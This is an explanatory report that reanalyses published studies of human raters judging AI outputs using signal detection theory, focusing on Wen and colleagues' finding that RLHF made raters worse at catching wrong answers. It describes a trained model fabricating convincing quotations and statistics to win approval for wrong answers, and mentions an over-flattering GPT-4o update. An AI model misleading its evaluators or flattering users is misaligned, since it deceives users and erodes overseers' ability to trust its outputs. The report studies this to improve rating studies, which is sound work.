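# Human raters fooled by AI outputs: reanalyzing published results as lost sensitivity or greater leniency

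## Why more approved mistakes can mean two different things

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, ask people to judge the models' outputs. Several studies, most of them from 2022 to 2024, measured how these raters' mistakes change when the model changes or when the raters get help. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that after a model was trained with RLHF, a common method, raters approved its wrong answers to reading questions about 24 percentage points more often and its wrong programs about 18 points more often. The paper concluded that the training "weakens humans' ability to evaluate".

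That may be right, but the two figures do not establish it. A rater can approve more wrong outputs either because right and wrong have become harder to tell apart or because the rater is approving more of everything, correct outputs included. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s, provides a separate measure of each. No published reanalysis appears to have applied it to these studies, so any such measure given for them below is a new calculation from the papers' own rates. Newer models have long surpassed the ones in these studies, but the studies still offer evidence about raters and about how to design a rating study.

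This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they adjust the first model until it produces outputs that the reward model scores highly. A wrong output that people like can therefore score as high as a correct one, and if raters favor confident prose, the reward model will probably learn to favor it too. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and some newer methods reward answers that a computer can check, but human approval still matters. When OpenAI explained why an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model too flattering, it listed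 an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as one possible cause.

### Hits, false alarms and the cut-off

Suppose a rater sees 100 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones in random order and must approve or reject each. "Correct" here means that the output passes the study's own gold standard, such as a full set of tests for a program. The invented results look like this:

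| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct output** | 80 (hits) | 20 (misses) |
| **Wrong output** | 30 (false alarms) | 70 (correct rejections) |

The hit rate, H, is the share of correct outputs that the rater approves, here 80%. The false-alarm rate, F, also called the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the rater approves, here 30%. Each row sums to 100, so the right-hand column adds no information.

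Papers differ in which outcome they call a "hit". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking AI-assisted work as a detection task, and its hits are errors that the person corrects. From here on, this report treats a correct output as the signal and approval as the "yes", so a hit is the approval of a correct output. A rater who catches a real flaw and rejects the output has made a correct rejection. If a rater imagines a flaw in a correct output, they are more likely to reject it, which would be a miss. Converting from the opposite convention leaves the measure of sensitivity defined below unchanged and reverses the sign of the measure of leniency.

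Signal detection theory assumes that a rater's yes or no depends on how likely the output seems to be right, or its perceived correctness. This varies among both correct and wrong outputs, but wrong outputs look worse on average. Plotted by perceived correctness, the two groups form overlapping bell curves, with the correct outputs further to the right. The rater approves everything to the right of some cut-off. H is the share of the correct curve beyond the cut-off, and F is the share of the wrong curve beyond it. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that H can rise while F falls only if the curves overlap less.

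Nobody can observe the curves, but H and F reveal the distances between them and the cut-off. The tool for this is the z-transform: z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the curve to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Put the centre of the wrong curve at 0, the centre of the correct curve at d′ and the cut-off at k, and give both curves a standard deviation of 1. Then

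z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k,

and subtracting the first from the second gives

**d′ = z(H) − z(F).**

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ = 0, the curves coincide and approval carries no information about correctness.

The criterion, c, locates the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves, which lies at d′/2:

**c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)].**

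A rater with c = 0 favours neither answer. A negative c means the rater is lenient, or leans towards approval, and a positive c means the rater is strict. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, which reverses these meanings.) For the rater in the table, z(80%) is 0.842 and z(30%) is −0.524, so d′ is about 1.37 and c is about −0.16. This rater tells right from wrong moderately well and leans slightly towards approval.

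If d′ stays at 1.37 and only the cut-off changes, a rater with a strict cut-off might approve 10% of wrong outputs and 53% of correct ones. Progressively looser cut-offs give 30% and 80%, then 45% and 89%, then 60% and 95%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve contains every combination of F and H possible at that sensitivity. A rater who becomes more lenient moves along this curve, while one who loses sensitivity moves to a lower curve.

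### One false-alarm rate, three explanations

F might rise from 30% to 45% after a round of RLHF. Whether that reflects lost sensitivity or greater leniency depends on how the hit rate changes, and the table shows three possibilities. The last two columns count judgments on the same 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs; d′ and c come from unrounded rates.

| | H | F | d′ | c | Mistaken judgments | Approvals |
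|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 50 | 110 |
| **After, H rises** | 89% | 45% | 1.37 | −0.56 | 56 | 134 |
| **After, H falls** | 67% | 45% | 0.57 | −0.16 | 78 | 112 |
| **After, H unchanged** | 80% | 45% | 0.97 | −0.36 | 65 | 125 |

If the hit rate rises to 89%, the rater has moved along the same ROC curve, so sensitivity is unchanged and only c has changed. If the hit rate falls to 67%, c is unchanged and sensitivity is much lower, because the rater now approves more wrong outputs and fewer correct ones. If the hit rate stays at 80%, both sensitivity and c fall. A paper that reported only the rise in F would be consistent with all three cases.

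The right remedy depends on whether raters have become more lenient or less sensitive. If a rater has only become more lenient, moving along the same curve, a firmer instruction or a penalty for approving bad work might be enough. But a rater whose d′ has dropped to 0.57 would have to be so strict to get F back down to 30% that only 52% of correct outputs passed. More time, better tools or outputs that are easier to check would help this rater more. Factories faced the same problem long ago with quality inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' willingness to object. Employers responded with remedies that would have failed if the inspectors had been becoming less able to detect faults.

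The overall error rate is no better a guide, since it rises in all three scenarios. It can even fall while F rises. Suppose 160 of the 200 outputs are correct instead of 100. The original rater then makes 44 mistakes, and the more lenient rater, with H at 89% and F at 45%, makes about 35, because approving more readily prevents more mistakes than it causes when most of the work is good. The two raters have the same sensitivity. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, found the reverse pattern, similar accuracy with opposite habits, when they used language models as the judges. Two small models had to decide whether a task called for a software tool. Their accuracy was 0.65 and 0.64, with tasks that needed the tool and tasks that didn't weighted equally. One model rarely used the tool even where it should have, and the other used it in most cases, including many where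 it should not have.

When both rates are known, the analysis can give a clear answer. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), the analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones during training, which could have simply taught them to answer "AI" more often. Their d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while their criterion moved by 0.12 towards answering "AI", a change that was not statistically significant (p = 0.230). The analysts got better at telling the images apart, though they may also have become slightly more inclined to answer "AI".

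Some psychologists try to "inoculate" people against fake news with games that teach the tricks of manipulation. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed published experiments and found that players became more likely to call news false in general, but no better at telling true from fake. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos did improve discrimination. Both teams distinguished sensitivity from bias and still disagreed, so conclusions drawn from reanalysing a handful of published percentages should be tentative.

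The standard formula for d′ assumes that both bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, d′ can change with the cut-off even when the curves' overlap stays the same. Suppose a rater has the same starting rates, H = 80% and F = 30%, but perceived correctness varies one and a half times as much among correct outputs as among wrong ones. If this rater lowers the cut-off until F reaches 45%, H rises to only 87%, and the formula shows d′ dropping from 1.37 to 1.23 although only leniency has changed. A single pair of rates is not enough to detect this problem. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, testing the assumption takes graded judgments, such as confidence ratings, which yield several points on the ROC curve. A small drop in d′ beside a large drop in c may therefore reflect unequal widths rather than lost sensitivity, but a drop from 1.37 to 0.57 would be hard to explain this way.

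### What a lower c does not show

The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to the rater's cutoff for approval. That midpoint moves whenever either curve does, so c can fall even if the rater hasn't relaxed their standard.

For the rater whose hit rate stays at 80% while F rises to 45%, the wrong curve is initially centred at 0, the correct curve at 1.37 and the midpoint at 0.68. The cut-off is at 0.52, so c = 0.52 − 0.68 = −0.16. If training makes the model's wrong outputs more convincing by 0.40 standard deviations and changes nothing else, the wrong curve moves to 0.40, and 45% of it now lies beyond the unchanged cut-off. H stays the same because correct outputs look the same as before. But the midpoint moves to 0.88, so c becomes 0.52 − 0.88 = −0.36. The rater has applied the same standard throughout, even though the lower c suggests greater leniency.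 In general, when wrong outputs alone become more convincing by some amount, d′ falls by that amount and c falls by half of it.

If correct and wrong outputs become more convincing by the same amount, the effect on H and F is the same as that of greater leniency. Moving both curves up by 0.40 without changing the cut-off gives H = 89% and F = 45%, exactly the rates of the purely lenient rater, and leaves d′ unchanged.

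Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, made this point with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. They simulated observers who classified lines of 5 and 7 centimetres as "short" or "long". The tails stretched or shrank the perceived length by 13%, and every observer used the same cut-off of 6 centimetres. The illusion changed only c, not d′, even though the simulation had altered what the observers saw. When the researchers reran the simulation with a moving cut-off and no illusion, they got similar values of both measures.

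They make an exception for cases in which only one of the two curves moves, and say that c then reflects only the decision. This exception fails when c is measured from the midpoint, as it is here. The rater whose cut-off stayed at 0.52 is a counterexample.

Memory researchers have had the same dispute. People who study a list of related words often "remember" a related word that was never on it. Some researchers attributed these false alarms to a more lenient criterion for such words. In *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory*, Wixted and Stretch (2000) replied that the data fit genuine false memories equally well, since the missing word may feel familiar.

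No formula can work out from hit and false-alarm rates alone what changed between two conditions. The curve for wrong answers, the curve for correct answers and the cut-off can all move, but the two rates supply only two changes. Determining all three requires information from outside those rates.

A study's design can sometimes give reason to think that the raters' cut-off did not move. Wen and colleagues did not tell their raters whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and a rater who does not know which model wrote an answer can hardly decide in advance to go easier on one of them. If the cut-off stayed the same, any rise in z(F) measures how much more convincing the wrong outputs became, and any rise in z(H) measures the same for the correct ones. In all three invented scenarios, the wrong outputs would then have gained 0.40 standard deviations. The correct outputs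 would have gained 0.40 where H rose to 89%, lost 0.40 where it fell to 67%, and stayed level where it remained at 80%. Blinding does not fully rule out a lower standard, because a long, confident answer might itself prompt a rater to check less carefully, though whether that counts as a lower standard or a more convincing output is partly a matter of definition.

Other designs give raters reasons to move the cut-off. Someone who has just read a list of alleged flaws may become warier of everything. Payment matters too. Kornbrot (2005), in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*, notes that rewards, penalties and the share of each kind of item should affect bias but not sensitivity, and that people usually shift their cut-off in the sensible direction, though less than would be optimal. If raters notice that a new model gets far more answers right, they have reason to approve more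 readily.

Sensitivity depends on the difficulty of the task as much as on the person. When the same people judge the outputs of two models and d′ is lower for one of them, that model's right and wrong outputs are harder to tell apart, but the people may not have lost any skill. Here, "sensitivity loss" means a fall in d′ between two conditions and "leniency shift" means a fall in c, whatever the cause. Where a study's published numbers could reflect either a change in sensitivity or a change in criterion, the verdict is "not separable".

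## How to recover the missing rates from a published paper

Papers about human raters often omit both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. They report how often the model was right, how often raters approved its outputs, and how often raters misjudged them. Those three figures are enough to calculate both rates if they all describe the same set of judgments.

Write p for correctness, the share of outputs that are correct. Write A for the approval rate, the share of all outputs that raters approve, and E for the evaluation error rate, the share of all outputs that they judge wrongly in either direction. Approvals include correct outputs and wrong ones, and errors include rejected correct outputs and approved wrong ones, so

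A = pH + (1 − p)F and E = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F.

Now add A and E. The sum counts every wrongly approved output twice, because such an output is both an approval and an error. It counts every correct output once, under A if the rater approved it and under E if not. Subtract the correct outputs, halve what remains, and the result is the wrongly approved outputs as a share of all outputs:

**(1 − p)F = (A + E − p)/2.**

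Subtracting A from E cancels the wrongly approved outputs and leaves the rejected correct outputs minus the approved correct ones. Adding p, which is the sum of those two groups, gives twice the rejected correct outputs. Their share of all outputs is therefore

**p(1 − H) = (E − A + p)/2.**

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 64% of its outputs and misjudge 28%. The first formula gives 16 wrongly approved outputs per 100, and the second gives 12 wrongly rejected ones. Since 40 outputs in 100 are wrong and 60 are correct, F is 16/40, or 40%, and H is 48/60, or 80%, so d′ is about 1.09 and c is about −0.29. Given correctness and any two of A, E, H and F, the same algebra yields the other two.

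If a paper rounds p, A and E to whole percentage points, each formula's result can be off by up to 0.75 points. When only a fifth of the outputs are wrong, this can lead to an error of almost 4 points in F.

The three figures can be consistent only if E is at least as large as the gap between A and p. For example, if 60% of outputs are correct and raters approve 80%, they must have wrongly approved at least 20% of all outputs, so E cannot be below 20%. If a paper's figures break this rule, they come from different sets of outputs or contain a mistake.

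### When a paper gives only the changes

The formulas are linear, so they also work on changes. The change in wrongly approved outputs is half of (change in A + change in E − change in p), and the change in wrongly rejected outputs is half of (change in E − change in A + change in p).

If training leaves correctness unchanged while approval rises by 10 points and error by 6, wrong approvals rise by 8 per 100 outputs and wrong rejections fall by 2, so F and H both rise. If approval instead rises by 4 points and error by 10, wrong approvals rise by 7 and wrong rejections by 3, so F rises and H falls. You can draw these conclusions without knowing any of the starting rates.

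The inference is harder if correctness also changes, because a worse model gives raters more wrong outputs to approve. An increase in wrong approvals proves that F rose only if correctness held steady or improved, and an increase in wrong rejections proves that H fell only if correctness held steady or got worse. If p changes a lot, you need the levels as well as the changes.

### What each pattern proves

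If F rises while H falls, the raters have lost sensitivity. Moving the cut-off can't send the two rates in opposite directions, because a rater who lowers it still approves everything that passed before, and one who raises it approves nothing new. This is why no ROC curve slopes downward. The proof assumes only that raters approve whatever looks good enough, so it doesn't require bell curves.

If F rises and H stays level, raters have again lost sensitivity, provided that the old ROC curve rises strictly between the old F and the new one. On such a curve, the extra false alarms would have come with extra hits, so a rater without the extra hits must be below it. ROC curves derived from bell curves always rise this way, but those from real data may not. For example, raters who already approve every correct output have no more hits to gain, so greater leniency can only add false alarms.

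In practice, "level" usually means "no significant change", which is a much weaker claim than no change at all. For the purely lenient rater in the earlier example, the hit rate H rose from 80% to 89% and F rose from 30% to 45%. With 100 correct outputs in each condition, the difference in H has a standard error of about 5 points, so a study could easily miss a real 9-point rise.

If both rates rise, their direction alone doesn't show whether the rater lost sensitivity or became more lenient. That depends on whether the new pair of rates lies above, on or below the old ROC curve, so you need the actual levels and an assumption about the curve's shape. Suppose the same rater starts approving a random portion of the outputs that would previously have failed. Both rates then climb in a straight line towards 100%, and when F reaches 45%, H is 84%. Lowering a cut-off should give at least as high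 an H at the same F, as long as better-looking outputs are more likely to be correct. An H below 84% at that F would therefore mean lost sensitivity under a wide range of curves, while an H of 86% would mean it only if the bell curves are about equally wide.

The evidence may not vary equally among right and wrong answers. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) measured how well three language models' probabilities for their own answers to factual questions separated right answers from wrong ones. The evidence varied more among right answers in all 42 conditions. Cacioli notes that experiments on human memory typically find a milder imbalance of the same kind.

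If F rose and the paper gives no information about H, we can't tell whether raters lost sensitivity or became more lenient. In studies that try to help raters, a lower F with a higher H means that sensitivity improved, but a fall in both rates could be due to greater strictness alone.

### Judgment worse than chance

E and p alone can sometimes show that d′ is negative. Approving everything gives an error rate of 1 − p, and rejecting everything gives p. A rater who approves the same share of correct and wrong outputs has an error rate between the two, and raising H above F from there can only lower it. So if E exceeds both p and 1 − p, H must be below F and d′ is negative. For a model that is right 55% of the time, any error rate above 55% would show this, sampling error aside.

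Raters can pass the test even if they are worse than chance at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. For example, if raters approve 80% of correct outputs and 90% of wrong ones, and the model is right 90% of the time, they misjudge only 27% of its outputs.

A cut-off alone cannot produce a negative d′. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when language models are used as judges, a general lean towards one answer cannot reverse the order in which the evidence ranks the items. In a pilot, four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. Each labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI, so all four seem to fail in the same way.

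The models' confidence ratings showed otherwise. Laubrock summarised these with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen AI message gets a higher "AI" rating than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 matches guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the prompt, so it could often rank the messages correctly although it rarely answered "AI". GPT-5.4-mini scored between 0.20 and 0.34, so it tended to give human messages higher "AI" ratings than AI messages.

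Laubrock's main study compared six openly available base models with the versions their developers had further trained as assistants. On the authorship question, this training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average. Dong and colleagues retrained four models to act more readily, which shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity.

### How far to trust a recovered d′

The z-transform has no finite value at 0% or 100%, so a group of raters who approve every correct output would have an infinite d′. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which Cacioli credits to Hautus (1995). Before computing the rates, it adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 each to the number of correct outputs and the number of wrong outputs. The correction requires counts, and when a score is perfect, the resulting d′ depends on the size of the study as well as on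 the raters. If raters approve 20 correct outputs out of 20, the corrected H is 97.6% and z(H) is 1.98. If they approve 200 out of 200, z(H) is 2.81.

For less extreme rates, the standard error of d′ comes from

SE² ≈ H(1 − H)/(n₁h₁²) + F(1 − F)/(n₀h₀²),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs, and h₁ and h₀ are the heights of the standard bell curve at z(H) and z(F). With 100 outputs of each kind and middling rates, the standard error is about 0.18, and the difference between two independent conditions has one of about 0.26. A fall in d′ from 1.37 to 0.57 would stand out clearly. A fall from 1.37 to 0.97 would not, though it might matter a great deal in practice.

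The criterion, c, is estimated more precisely than d′, with half the standard error. If d′ and c both truly fell by 0.40, the estimated change in a study of this size would be about three standard errors from zero for c and about one and a half for d′. A significant change in c alongside a non-significant change in d′ is therefore weak evidence that only leniency changed.

These figures are calculated as if every judgment were independent, but judgments by the same rater are usually similar. If each rater judges 10 correct outputs and any two of those judgments correlate at 0.1, the standard error of H is about 1.4 times what it would be if they were independent. When each rater sees both correct and wrong outputs, differences in leniency between raters move H and F in the same direction, so they largely cancel in d′ but make c less certain. Differences in skill make d′ less certain. Readers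 can't correct for either kind of difference if a paper reports only overall percentages.

Pooling raters also biases d′ itself. Suppose two raters both have a d′ of 2. The lenient one approves 98% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, while the strict one approves 50% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones. Their pooled rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. If a new model or tool made raters disagree more about how strict to be, the pooled d′ would fall even if no individual rater had become less sensitive.

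A paper may calculate F from every wrong output but A and E from only a subset, such as the questions on which raters finished in time. Rates combined this way don't describe any real group of judgments. Even when the subsets are consistent, the wrong outputs before and after training differ. If training removes the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones are harder to spot, so F rises and d′ falls even though the model has not become better at making a given mistake look right.

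### The fake-news reanalysis and its critics

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed five papers on anti-misinformation games: Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), Basol and colleagues (2020 and 2021), Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020) and Maertens and colleagues (2021). In the games, *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, the player spreads misinformation. Participants rated true and fake headlines on a seven-point scale before and after playing, and most of the papers had a control group that played Tetris or nothing. One paper collected ratings of true headlines but didn't report them, so it gives only the equivalent of F.

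The raw ratings gave six usable points on each ROC curve instead of one, so the reanalysis could use AUC to measure sensitivity and B″D to measure bias. Neither measure assumes bell curves. B″D runs from −1 (extreme leniency) to +1 (extreme strictness). The table gives the means before and after.

| | AUC, game | AUC, control | B″D, game | B″D, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) | 0.88 → 0.91 | – | −0.09 → 0.04 | – |
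| Basol and colleagues (2020) | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.07 → 0.24 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), headline set A | 0.75 → 0.78 | – | 0.21 → 0.36 | – |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), headline set B | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 0.14 → 0.17 | 0.06 → 0.08 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), experiment 1 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.16 → 0.14 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| Maertens and colleagues (2021), experiment 2 | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.20 | −0.01 → 0.03 |
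| Basol and colleagues (2021), study 1 | 0.89 → 0.90 | – | 0.03 → 0.13 | – |
| Basol and colleagues (2021), study 2 | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.05 → 0.21 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

Strictness rose by 0.57 standard deviations in the game groups and 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference (p = 0.012). AUC rose by 0.17 in the game groups and 0.09 in the control groups, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.606). The evidence that the games made people more suspicious is therefore stronger than the evidence that they failed to improve discrimination. AUC rose in seven of the eight game groups, so the games may also have improved discrimination slightly.

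The largest study shows how the choice of items can distort the result. Participants already rated its two true headlines, about Donald Trump's border wall and Brexit, 6.1 out of 7 on average. Growing suspicion could hardly lower those ratings, but it could lower the ratings of the fake headlines. This is the flat part of the ROC curve, where a change in F alone doesn't show whether sensitivity changed.

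The original researchers had taken it as a good sign that ratings of fake headlines changed more than ratings of true ones. That comparison is close to using H − F, which can change even when d′ doesn't, because ROC curves bend. A rater whose d′ stays at 1.37 can move from F = 30% and H = 80% to F = 60% and H = 95%. H − F then drops from 50 points to 35, and if half the items are correct, the share of right judgments drops from 75% to 67%. Both drops look like lost sensitivity, but only the cut-off has moved. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke object to differences between average ratings on similar grounds in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*.

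A larger study would measure the same misleading drop more precisely, and a faithful replication would find it again. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, this happened with police lineups. A 2011 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues favoured showing witnesses the suspects one at a time, because many studies had found a higher ratio of H to F that way. But that ratio rises whenever people become stricter. For the rater with a d′ of 1.37, it is 2.7 when F is 30% and 5.3 when F is 10%. Mickes and colleagues drew ROC curves in 2012 and found that showing all the suspects together was better. Heit and Rotello (2014) likewise found that people's readiness to accept bad arguments with believable conclusions was a response bias, not the flaw in reasoning that researchers had taken it for.

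In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) had four teams of students repeat a 2020 fake-news game experiment by Basol and colleagues, using more true items and 353 participants in all. Every team replicated the original finding that players believed fake tweets less. But players also believed true tweets less, by almost as much (0.51 standard deviations, against 0.58 for fake tweets). AUC did not change, and a Bayesian test favoured "no effect on sensitivity" by about eight to one, so the replications did not support the published explanation for the effect.

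The main reply came from Simchon and colleagues, whose larger reanalysis found better discrimination and no general rise in suspicion. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, was partly persuaded but noted that all 33 experiments in the reanalysis came from the research group that promotes the method. If those experiments shared a weakness, such as fake headlines that were unrealistically easy to recognise once a player knew the tricks, combining the experiments would not remove it.

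One of the strongest results in favour of the games did not replicate. Iyengar and colleagues (2023) tested 1,002 people in India and found that sensitivity rose by 0.45 standard deviations after *Bad News*, but every participant saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, so the second set may have been easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the design with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. Their sample was too small to rule out a slight benefit, and even the participants who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so easier headlines may not fully explain the original gain. Studies of RLHF cannot swap the sets, because the outputs before and after training differ by design.

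## Reading-comprehension answers before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues could not show raters identical outputs before and after training, but they came close for part of their data. Their reading questions had only two possible answers, so when the model got a question wrong both before and after training, it gave the same wrong answer and only its argument differed. The researchers calculated the false-alarm rate from these questions alone. This rules out the possibility that training had removed the easy mistakes and left the hard ones. It also means the false-alarm rate covers a different set of judgments from the paper's other figures, which makes the hit rate harder to recover.

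### What the raters saw and did

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 3,700 words. Each question originally had four options. Wen and colleagues kept the correct one, on which three to five people had voted without a time limit, and the wrong one that had drawn the most votes. The model chose one of the two and argued for it. A rater then saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. A person reading at an ordinary speed would get through about a fifth of an average passage in that time.

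The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate 531 argued answers. They then ran RLHF twice from this starting point, each time with a different reward model. The "task-specific" reward model was trained on 8,525 human judgments of argued answers to questions like these. The "general" one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' replies.

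The team hired 45 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a trial round of ten arguments each, the team dropped the ten least suitable raters, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. The remaining 35 are probably stricter than the average paid rater. They earned $3 for a right judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had no financial reason to favor approving answers. They did not know which model had written an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice.

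Raters gave their confidence in the model's answer as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection. If a persuasive argument leads hesitant raters to pick a side, they will approve some answers, both correct and wrong, that they would otherwise have marked "unsure". The criterion, c, will then fall even if the raters have become more decisive rather than more lenient. Counting "unsure" as rejection does not push the error rate above chance, though, because rejecting every answer gives an error rate of 50% when half the answers are correct.

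Each comparison used 250 questions. The researchers chose 200 that both versions of the model had got right or both had got wrong, balanced between the two kinds, and 50 that only one version had got right. They then reweighted the judgments so that the figures for correctness, approval and error would reflect the average question.

The paper does not report the weights, which affect the precision of the results. If the two versions disagreed on half of all questions, the 50 sampled questions on which they disagreed would carry half the weight, and the sample of 250 would be only as precise as about 160 equally weighted questions. The standard errors below assume 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs per model, with one independent judgment of each. One judgment per output roughly fits the 150 hours of rating that Wen and colleagues report for the whole project.

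### The task-specific reward: lost sensitivity

After training with the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 percentage points and the evaluation error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false-alarm rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Wen and colleagues describe correctness as barely changed and show its level only in a bar chart.

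If correctness stayed the same, wrong approvals rose by (6.0 + 15.6)/2 = 10.8 per 100 outputs and wrong rejections by (15.6 − 6.0)/2 = 4.8. Raters approved a larger share of the wrong answers (F) and a smaller share of the correct ones (H), which is a loss of sensitivity. This conclusion would hold even if correctness had risen or fallen by ten points from a starting level of 50%, because F would still have risen and H fallen.

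An error rate of 58.5% is also worse than chance if the model was right between 41.5% and 58.5% of the time. Its accuracy was probably in that range, since the same starting model was right about 52% of the time in the other experiment. Tossing a coin would have given these raters an error rate of about 50%, and reversing every judgment would have given them 41.5%.

Estimating d′ requires knowing or assuming what share of the answers are correct. Assuming 50% is convenient because the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F) then equals 1 − 2E, where E is the raters' error rate, whatever F is. Under this assumption, the hit rate was 14 points above the false-alarm rate before RLHF and 17 points below it after. Adding the published false-alarm rates to these differences gives hit rates of 55.2% before training and 48.1% after, so d′ fell from about 0.36 to about −0.44.

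That fall is about three standard errors. The final value is a little over two standard errors below zero, so the evidence that raters lost sensitivity is stronger than the evidence that they ended up worse than chance. Most raters (71%) made more errors on the trained model's answers, which is another sign that the decline was real. A paired t-test comparing each rater's error rates on the two models gave p = 0.003.

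Wen and colleagues' examples help explain why F rose. The starting model's errors were often easy to spot, for example when it began by defending option A and ended up defending option B. The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The starting model offered general reasoning for the wrong option. The trained model supported the same option with what looked like quotations from the article, with researchers' names, percentages and sums in billions of dollars. A rater agreed, citing the "statement and statistics" as support.

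These examples all involve wrong answers, so they don't explain why raters also approved fewer correct ones. Better arguments should have helped the correct answers too. Perhaps raters who look for a made-up quotation and can't find it become suspicious of a correct answer, but Wen and colleagues did not test this. The 7-point fall in H may also be partly noise, since it is only about one standard error. Even if H had really stayed level, the raters would still have lost sensitivity.

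The researchers also checked whether raters had put less effort into judging the trained model, and found that they used the full three minutes for both models. Because three minutes was the limit, this cannot rule out a difference in effort, but it does show that raters were not simply accepting the trained model's answers without checking them.

### The general reward: probably lost sensitivity, plus leniency

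Training with the general reward gave a less clear-cut result. The error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2% and the false-alarm rate from 46.7% to 70.2%, while approval rose by 9.4 points. Wen and colleagues report that correctness fell by 1.8 points, and a later critique of the study puts it at about 52% before training and 50% after.

Wrong approvals therefore rose by (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 per 100 outputs, and wrong rejections fell by (9.4 − 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 1.9. There were 1.8 fewer correct answers to reject, but that could explain the fall only if raters had been rejecting every correct answer. So the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rose this time, and whether raters lost sensitivity or became more lenient depends on the levels of those rates.

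This rough estimate assumes that 52% of answers were correct before training and that F was 46.7%, which puts H at 64.6%. Applying the published changes gives an F of about 64% and an H of about 67% after training. A rater who had only become more lenient would have an H of about 79% at that F. Even a rater who approved a random share of the answers they would previously have rejected would have an H of 76%. On these estimates, d′ fell from about 0.46 to about 0.10, and c fell from −0.15 to −0.40.

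The fall in d′ is only about 1.4 standard errors, so by itself it could easily be due to chance. The 7.4-point rise in the error rate after training is further evidence of lost sensitivity. If raters had kept their original sensitivity and simply approved answers 9.4 points more often, the error rate would have risen by less than one point, to about 41.6%. When about half the answers are correct, extra approvals produce almost as many new right judgments as new mistakes, unless sensitivity is high. The evidence for lost sensitivity is therefore about as strong as the evidence that the error rate really rose.

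Wen and colleagues have better evidence on that point than a difference of 1.4 standard errors. The error rate rose for 76% of raters, and the paired t-test again gave p = 0.003. Comparing raters with themselves removes some noise that the rough standard error includes. But Wen and colleagues do not say whether they reweighted each rater's errors before the test. If they didn't, the result mostly reflects the matched questions, where F rose by 23.5 points. Lost sensitivity combined with some leniency is the more likely explanation, but the published numbers do not rule out leniency alone.

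If the blinded raters kept the same cut-off, wrong answers became about 0.43 standard deviations more convincing and correct answers about 0.07. Those two shifts would account for the entire fall in both d′ and c.

### A false-alarm rate from different questions

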